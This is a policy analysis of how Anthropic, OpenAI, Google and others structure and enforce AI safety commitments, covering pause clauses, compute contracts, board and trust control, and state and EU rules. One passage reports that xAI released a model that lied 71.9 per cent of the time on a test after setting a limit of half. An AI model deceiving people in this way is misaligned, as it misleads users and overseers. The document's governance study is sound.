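Version 3 roughly ranks Anthropic's commitments. If rivals neglect safety, Anthropic can leave the industry recommendations unmet, but it has said it will keep its ASL-3 protections. Roadmap goals fall somewhere between the two, since the company gets a poor grade if it misses one.

This order shows how firm each commitment is, but a finance director couldn't use it to decide what to cut. Anthropic attaches no costs to its commitments, so there is no funding line. The roadmap covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy work, but if the company had to reduce safety spending by a quarter, a manager could not learn from it whether to shrink all four equally or cancel one project. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. Keeping the logs but stopping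 the analysis would save some money and lose nearly all the benefit, as with the monitoring system without responders in the earlier example.

The policy makes one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". Anthropic gives no figure for what is sufficient. Williams and Freund suggest that it could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, which they consider relatively cheap. Such a minimum would be the closest thing in the policy to protected money. It would matter most in a budget shortage, which the policy makes no provision for.

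### The appendix on competitors

Anthropic kept a conditional form of the pause in an appendix that describes three scenarios. Two of them depend on a "highly capable" model. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research.

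Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double speed needs an 81-fold gain. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI, so the threshold would not be crossed if AI only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

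In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited AI with much of the gain. This is close to the kind of evidence the threshold requires. But METR looked at one class of task, and AI may already have been speeding up the work a year earlier. Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold.

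If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. For example, suppose it is 20 weeks ahead, considers a lead of less than 8 weeks insignificant, and needs 16 weeks of safety work. If it stops while its rivals continue, its lead shrinks by a week every week. After 12 weeks it may resume, with 4 weeks of safety work still to do.

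If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or one on the way, can make a convincing case for safety, it must match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does. The duty lapses if even one rival falls short. If four rivals each had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting this standard, all four would meet it about 41 per cent of the time. The evidence must also cover unreleased models, which rivals have good reason to keep secret.

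**General upleveling** applies when a competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to catch up, but does not have to delay anything. This duty also applies to ordinary models, and it could help good safeguards spread.

None of these duties to delay applies when Anthropic is roughly level with a rival that has weak safeguards. Yet the company cites that danger as its reason for rewriting the policy, and calls the situation "likely enough that we want to prepare for it". In such a case it must explain its reasoning, compare its models with those of competitors, describe its efforts to obtain regulation and get the approval of the board and the trust. Once it has completed these procedural steps, it can go ahead with a model that it considers dangerous.

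### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Transformer's newsletter *The end of voluntary pauses*, published that week, reported Kaplan's explanation that Anthropic had hoped its example would lead to legislation or an international treaty, but "that hasn't materialized as of yet". Kaplan argued that a company that stopped training frontier models while others continued would lose its ability to study the most capable systems, and with it much of its credibility when warning about them. This is the problem of mutual restraint that Schelling described, since Anthropic had promised to hold back without any such promise from its competitors.

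Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, also argued that staff who assess a model are under pressure to find that it hasn't crossed a threshold when crossing it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. As a result, he argued, the promise to pause is never used and the public can't trust the assessment. He also thought the old goals were too ambitious to be useful. He compared them to trying to set a world record in a 5-kilometre race, when he would run faster by trying to beat his own best time.

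Anthropic's statements lend the argument some support. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, the threshold then in force. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later version 3.0 abolished that threshold and left only the much higher one for a doubling of progress. Karnofsky's argument implies that this removed a source of bias, but a sceptic will notice that Anthropic dropped the threshold just as its models came close to it. However, Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for such models without waiting for them to cross the threshold,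 and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

Even without the promise, Anthropic still has a reason to find that a model falls short of a threshold, because a finding that the model is highly capable can still lead to a delay or a compulsory outside review. This bias now arises at one distant threshold instead of several nearer ones.

Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepted that the reasoning made sense on its own terms. However, he objected to the claim that Anthropic "cannot" make certain commitments alone, and thought "will not" would be more accurate. In his view, the company most associated with safety had shown that voluntary commitments do not work. Chris Painter of METR was concerned that without a hard threshold, the danger could grow in small steps, none alarming enough to make anyone stop.

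Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they saw little value in keeping the promise on paper, and they welcomed the Risk Reports. But they also noted that the reports cannot replace a pause as a warning. By pausing, Anthropic would have shown governments and the public, in a way that was hard to ignore, that a leading developer thought the danger was serious. A long document with the same conclusion would attract much less attention if the company released the model anyway.

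In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, written before he rewrote Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky (2024) described such policies as early products that companies should release, test and improve. He suggested that critics should worry less about missing rigour and ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions. Anthropic does well on frequency, with nine versions in less than three years, and it has answered some questions, for example by giving the trust a say over outside reviewers. However, this standard does not cover whether revisions strengthen or weaken a policy, so a company could do well on frequency while weakening its policy with each revision.

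### Rival clauses at other developers

Anthropic's promise to pause was never unconditional, because it had a rival clause like OpenAI's from the start. In 2023 a footnote allowed looser restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the company widened this to any case where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

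In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with that capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is looser. It describes some of its measures as recommendations for the industry, on the grounds that they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and says that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

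| Developer | What permits weaker safeguards | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency | Very few cases would qualify |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No trigger needed, because the stricter measures are only recommendations outside the scenarios | Explain the decision, and get board and trust approval if the comparison with rivals was important |
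| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Confirm, announce, add no meaningful risk, stay above the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers not adopting similar measures | None in the clause itself |

OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed, and the duty to announce a change gives outsiders something to check. But the requirement to stay more protective than the rival still allows a large reduction in protection. If OpenAI's protection scored 80 on some scale and a careless competitor's scored 30, OpenAI could drop to 31 and still meet the requirement. Only the judgment about overall risk could then prevent such a drop, and OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

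Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. Under its old policy, it began with a high standard and could lower it if rivals fell behind. Now it begins with a lower standard and raises it if rivals do well or if it has a clear lead. In theory, both policies can lead to the same safeguards, but the old one required the company to lower its standard visibly, whereas now it can keep the lower standard by doing nothing. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, reported that pause commitments had weakened.

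### Anthropic's finances

Lack of cash does not explain any of this. When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger reserves among non-bank companies at the end of June. The share sale in November then raised $81 billion, though part of that sum may go to existing shareholders, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covered their shares as well as new ones.

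Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly 150 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026, from 4.7 billion dollars to 11.6 billion. Press reports put the third quarter at 16.8 billion, a further rise of about 45 per cent. The company had a net loss of 80.7 billion dollars in the first half, but 72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for notes that investors could exchange for shares, which became more valuable as the company did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives the operating loss for those six months as 693 million dollars, with a first operating profit of nearly 1 billion in the second quarter.

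Anthropic's long-term contracts for compute are the main financial risk. The public prospectus omits the total, and estimates differ because they count different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares two of them. Reuters, using an earlier confidential draft, reported at least 518 billion dollars over a decade, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic would owe whether or not it used the capacity. MarketWatch's estimate of up to 807 billion dollars is higher because it includes spending that may never happen.

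Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that the five largest contracts would cost an average of 103 billion dollars a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue and about one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. With no other income or expenses, 131 billion dollars would cover the five contracts for about fifteen months. Anthropic expects to pay out of growing sales, so it could face a severe budget shortage if growth stalled. Because the suppliers could sue for their money and nobody could sue over a missed roadmap goal, the contracts would come ahead of the safety work even if managers made no decision about priorities.

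Anthropic now has plenty of cash, but it still faces competitive pressure because safety work and paying customers need the same chips. It said in the prospectus that demand for its models regularly exceeded its available compute. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve customers and earned $16.29 billion, or nearly $7 for each dollar of that compute. If waiting customers would pay at the same rate, moving $1 million worth of chips from customers to safety research would cost Anthropic almost $7 million in sales.

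### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

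The company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now adding more than 100, including some senior team leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. According to Scripps News, it had also paused the general release of new frontier models, although it had updated its top models earlier in November.

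Finally, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei called this an experiment and wanted a law requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. For a company that produced such a model every six months, 14 days would be about 8 per cent of the cycle, and 60 to 90 days would be between a third and a half. The exemption could be broad, because Pachocki described an overlap between alignment and capabilities research, and Anthropic decides how to classify each project.

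Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, as METR estimated, six weeks without any progress would have set it back about as much as twelve weeks in 2025. But only the pretraining of one model stopped, and Anthropic could go on refining and selling the models it had. Its share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but that may not mean investors accepted the delay, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes at that day's close and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

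Outsiders cannot confirm the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary by a software engineer who is sceptical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see pretraining begin. The engineer accepts that the schedule did change, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay, and a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the October filing disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and other secrets from theft. Tech Trenches takes this to be the delay that Amodei announced in November. The purpose and length are consistent with that, but Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed it.

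If it was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it before the listing and presented it first as a risk to revenue and later as a safety measure. That would count somewhat in the company's favour, because it would have chosen to slow down when it was about to ask investors for money, and it warned them that pauses might leave it behind its competitors. It would also mean that the November announcement contained less new restraint than the headlines implied.

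The delay is hard to reconcile with the reasons Anthropic gave in February, when Kaplan argued against stopping while others went ahead. Amodei was now doing that for six weeks, without agreement from rivals and, as far as is known, without invoking any duty under the appendix. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had read the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. He also took its core business plan to be using AI to build better AI, which the 14-day wait interrupts. Hashim was therefore partly right about "cannot". The company can sustain a short unilateral delay, but an open-ended pause is different because six weeks gives up part of a lead and a year might give up all of it. Amodei still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build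 AI safely.

Anthropic could also reverse the delay without legal consequences. It alone decides what counts as enough progress by January, and it could end the 14-day experiment at any time. Independent evaluators inside the company would help, because they could see the schedule and the test results. Anthropic promised in September to admit some evaluators, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they were supposed to have. Amodei doesn't consider voluntary restraint enough. He called for mandatory risk assessments and testing, with regulators able to block a model, because a single developer that ignored the standards could endanger everyone.

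The delay is weak evidence of how Anthropic would act if money were short. Anthropic could use its reserves to pay the staff it moved, and because customers were waiting for compute, it could probably find other uses for chips that were not training the new model. Once the five largest contracts are running in full, six weeks of the capacity they provide will cost about 12 billion dollars, most of which the company may owe even if it trains nothing. If demand were weak then, Anthropic would have few customers for the idle chips and a strong financial reason to start the next model early.

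## Company charters and laws that bind AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their safety policies whenever their decision-makers agree. A charter or a law is harder to change, and someone outside management may be able to enforce it in court. Either could protect safety work from a budget cut, but only if it covers that work's funding and the person entitled to enforce it has a reason to do so.

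### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. The directors of such a company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

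Delaware's General Corporation Law assigns no weights to these interests. Directors who carefully considered safety and then halved a testing team to avoid a loss would probably have done their duty. A court would normally accept the decision if they had informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest, and had not acted so unreasonably that nobody of sound judgment would agree.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance. They need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth 2 million dollars if that is less. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made a suit much easier to bring. OpenAI is worth 500 billion dollars and has not listed its shares, so its shareholders would need a stake worth 10 billion dollars to sue. Investors who can sue may profit from a cut to safety, while users, neighbours and employees without enough shares have no claim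 under this rule, however badly the cut affects them.

The structure is more helpful to directors who want to spend money on safety. Anthropic warned investors that its decisions might conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It also warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Investors who bought shares after reading this will find it hard to complain about a costly delay. But the structure only allows directors to delay a product and doesn't require them to.

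### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, had to decide whether to oppose its restructuring. In October 2025 they let OpenAI move its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, counted 20 concessions that OpenAI made in return. Many of these are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October.

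The most important concession limits what the company's directors may consider when they make decisions about safety and security. In 2025 the campaigners wrote that directors must "prioritize" the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, over shareholders' interests. But Not For Private Gain (2026) says that directors must consider only the mission and cannot consider shareholders' financial interests at all. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, also used the word "only", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

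The difference between putting the mission first and considering only the mission would matter in a close case. Suppose a month of extra tests would slightly reduce a small risk but cost 500 million dollars in sales. Under the first rule, a director might decide that the gain is too small to justify the loss. Under the second, the director would have to ignore the lost sales, at least as a loss to shareholders.

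Even under the strict version, financial concerns could still influence safety in two ways. First, someone has to decide what counts as a safety decision. Releasing a dangerous model plainly does, but managers could present a budget that halves the monitoring team as a financial matter. Second, a director could argue that OpenAI must stay solvent to pursue its mission at all. That argument is weak when the company is rich but much stronger when it is short of cash.

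The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Unless the committee intervenes, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, after advice from an internal group. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

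Its members need some independence from the company to play that role. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, did not sit on the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Many of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

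The attorneys general are better placed to enforce these promises than most outsiders, since they gain nothing from a release. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice before it restricts the foundation's governance rights, and they have reserved the right to go to court. However, to act on a breach, they first need to know about it, and Aprill points out that OpenAI has to publish very little about how it governs itself.

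When the deal was new, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control of OpenAI "illusory" because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it does not appear to have said whether the committee had any part in that decision.

The events of November 2023 partly support Weissman's doubt. The nonprofit's board had a clear legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but after pressure from staff and investors he was back four days later, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, had caused the dismissal. Still, a committee that stopped a valuable product during a bad year could expect similar pressure.

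### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between two bodies, each of which holds one special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. An entity owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share pays its holder anything, although the founders also own ordinary shares. The public's shares can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the vote, however many the company issues.

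A majority of the founders decides how to vote their share, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If the founders cannot agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. Lichtenberg reports that the share lapses once the entity has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* puts the end about three years after that point. The trust's share has no expiry date.

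The trust's board majority is less secure than most accounts suggest. They give it four of the seven seats, but according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, it fully controls only three. It nominates a fourth director, but the founders are likely to control the board committee that must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that person.

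| Position or decision | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Three directors | The trust elects and removes them |
| Three directors | Shareholders elect them, so the founders normally decide |
| Seventh director | The trust nominates, and the board's nominating committee must consent |
| Chief executive | The board |
| New trustees | Existing trustees choose them, in consultation with Anthropic |
| End of the trust | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders |

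Anthropic's trustees cannot forbid the chief executive to release a new model that they think is too dangerous. They have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Anthropic's policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, except that the trust and the board must approve a risk report that relies heavily on a comparison with rivals. In all other cases, the trustees have to work through the directors. If the board splits three against three, the seventh director decides, and neither the trust nor the founders' side can replace that director alone.

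If the board voted to hold the model back, the founders could still try to abolish the trust. They would need the agreement of all seven founders and the support of a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). One dissenting founder could therefore block the move. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" in a dispute over a delay. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the two groups together to overrule the trust.

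Anthropic's founders each own shares worth more than 20 billion dollars, though they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Its 5,300 employees hold an estimated 232 billion dollars, or about 44 million each on average. In a year of falling revenue, a delay that lowered the share price would cost both groups far more than it would cost the trustees, who have no financial stake.

If the dispute were reversed and the chief executive refused to release a profitable model, public shareholders could not outvote the founders to force him. The board could replace him, but it would need the support of at least one director whom the trust had elected or nominated. The structure protects a cautious chief executive better than it protects the public from an incautious one.

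The trustees' expertise also matters. The four serving in October 2026 were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and the fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Such trustees may be well able to question a budget, but they would depend on others to judge whether a cheaper set of tests was good enough.

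The trust's legal form also complicates enforcement. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect them. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for an aim and not for particular people (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023), so someone else must have the right to enforce it. Sharma's *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) found that the trustees, the company and the founders' entity all have that right. Outside shareholders can sue only if they have held 10 per cent of a class of voting shares for a year, and they must keep that stake until the case ends. The class excludes the trustees' shares and the founders' special share. If it were worth a trillion dollars, the required stake would be worth 100 billion.

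Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic hold back its Mythos model for several months in 2026, when the company felt it was ahead of its rivals. This is evidence that the arrangement does not hinder caution, but nobody has yet seen what happens when the trust and the founders disagree.

### California's duty to follow a published framework

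California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of the developers' voluntary practices a legal duty. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate and protects unreleased models from theft. The state defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage in a single incident.

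California's SB 53 lets AI developers choose what to promise, and it sets no minimum budget or ranking of safeguards. A developer that promised a monitoring team of 30 people would have to keep it, while one that promised "appropriate monitoring" could argue that five were enough. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, equal to about eleven minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties.

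A company may worry more about damage to its reputation than about the fine. It can avoid both by amending its framework before departing from it, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose that our developer wants to cut its monitoring team from 30 people to ten and release a model on 1 March. Making the cut without changing the framework would break the law. But if the developer amends the framework on 28 February, it can make the cut and release the model the next day, then publish the new text and its reasons as late as 30 March. It may not lie about what it has done, but it does not need the state to approve its reason, which could simply be that revenue was lower than expected.

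Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the law has three gaps: no barrier to weakening a promise, weak minimum standards, and a lack of independent checks. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to developers' safety policies, and draws on several of its complaints.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for models with this classification. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

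OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was clear. If they are right, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 forbids. The attorney general does not appear to have announced any action, so no court has said how precisely a company must write its promises or whether unclear wording should be read in the company's favor.

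Google faced a similar complaint in the same month. It had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. Its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. The increase looks material, but Google had not defined "material" with a number.

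Even a numerical limit can leave room for dispute about which models it covers. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI set a firm limit under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, arguing that the limit did not apply to such models. Outsiders could see the discrepancy at once because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

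Anthropic found another way to limit its legal duties. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, setting out tiers of risk without firmly tying safeguards to them. On this account, Anthropic did not need to amend the compliance framework when it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, because the promise was in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

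A law that punishes companies for breaking detailed promises gives them a reason to keep their promises vague. Gallagher proposes that someone other than the companies write the standards, much as an independent board writes American accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, counters that the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to define the best practices, and regards SB 53's flexibility as a strength. His point is stronger for technical tests than for budgets, because a rule requiring notice before a company cuts its safety staff by more than a tenth would not need revision with every new model.

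### Resources under the European Union's code

Of these instruments, only the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals directly with resources. The provision is in the chapter on safety and security, which covers models powerful enough to pose systemic risks. Developers that sign this chapter assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking those risks. Their management bodies must oversee the allocation of appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power, to the people responsible.

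The word "appropriate" refers to the risks from the developer's models. If a company's revenue falls by a third but its models are as dangerous as before, it has no obvious reason under this provision to spend less on managing those risks. To spend less, it would have to show that it could manage them equally well with less money, or reduce them, for example by withdrawing a model. In this respect the code is stricter than any of the American instruments.

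The code, however, sets no minimum number of staff, share of compute or order in which to make cuts. A regulator who suspected that a team of ten was too small would have to show that the risks required a larger one, and the developer would know far more about both the team and the risks. The code does require signatories to record how and why they change their frameworks and to give the EU's AI Office access to the full text, so the office can at least compare an old promise with a new one.

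Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. But the EU's AI Act legally requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they sign, and following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance. A developer that left the code to save money would still have to show that it met these duties by other means.

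The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties for only four months, since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with 50 billion dollars of revenue, the maximum fine is 1.5 billion dollars, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission would have to prove a breach of the act, not just of the code.

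### New York's law and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not specify how much developers must spend on safety or the order in which they should make cuts. Such state laws may not last, since the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override them and did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them, according to Gallagher.

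The federal government has instead relied on an agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on what he called superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). An auditor could check whether a company had kept any safety budget it had promised, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

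### If revenue falls 30 per cent short

A hypothetical developer expects revenue of 100 next year. It has signed contracts for 60 of compute and plans to spend 10 on safety and 25 on everything else, leaving a surplus of 5. Revenue turns out to be 70. After paying for the compute, it has 10 left for work budgeted at 35. If it has no reserves and cuts safety and other spending by the same proportion, safety spending drops from 10 to about 2.9. Because the compute contracts are paid first, a 30 per cent shortfall in revenue causes a 71 per cent cut in safety spending.

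| Instrument | What it fixes | What happens to the safety budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Interests to weigh, but no amount or order | Directors may cut it after weighing those interests |
| OpenAI's agreements | The mission before shareholders on safety decisions, but no amount | Directors may not cut it for shareholders' sake, if they treat the cut as a safety decision |
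| Anthropic's trust | Who chooses directors, but no amount or order | The trust can replace some directors but cannot restore the money |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, and whatever the company itself promises | The company may cut it after amending any promise that stands in the way |
| EU code | Resources appropriate to the risks, but no figure or order | The company must show that 2.9 is enough |
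| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| White House accord | Controls and audits, but no amount or order | No legal consequence |

OpenAI's safety committee has one power that is not in the table. It can require safeguards as a condition of release, so it could block a model until the company restored the monitoring team. The company would then have to find the money or forgo the sales. But a developer needs a new product most when it is short of revenue, so the committee would be blocking the release when doing so cost the company the most.

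Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this kind of conflict in 2024. By Gallagher's account, they argued that the investors and compute suppliers who pay for very large training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company that starts with good intentions comes under pressure to maximise profit. Suppliers would put the most pressure on a developer with large fixed contracts and few reserves.

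Sharma recommends that boards ask the finance director, before approving a launch, what a 90-day delay would cost. The answer should cover computing bills, obligations to customers, cash and staff pay. Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost 103 billion dollars a year when they are running in full, or about 25 billion for 90 days. Anthropic could have paid that from the 131 billion it held in October 2026. The imaginary developer would owe its suppliers about 15 during the delay but has 10 left for the whole year.

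## BP's Texas City refinery and the statistics on money and accidents

Frontier AI developers have not yet had to cut safety work because their money ran out, so evidence about such cuts must come from older industries. One of the best-documented cases is the oil refinery at Texas City, near Houston, which BP took over when it merged with Amoco in 1999. An explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), for which investigators reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews. On the agency's advice, BP set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former Secretary of State, to examine safety management at its five American refineries.

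### How the tower overflowed

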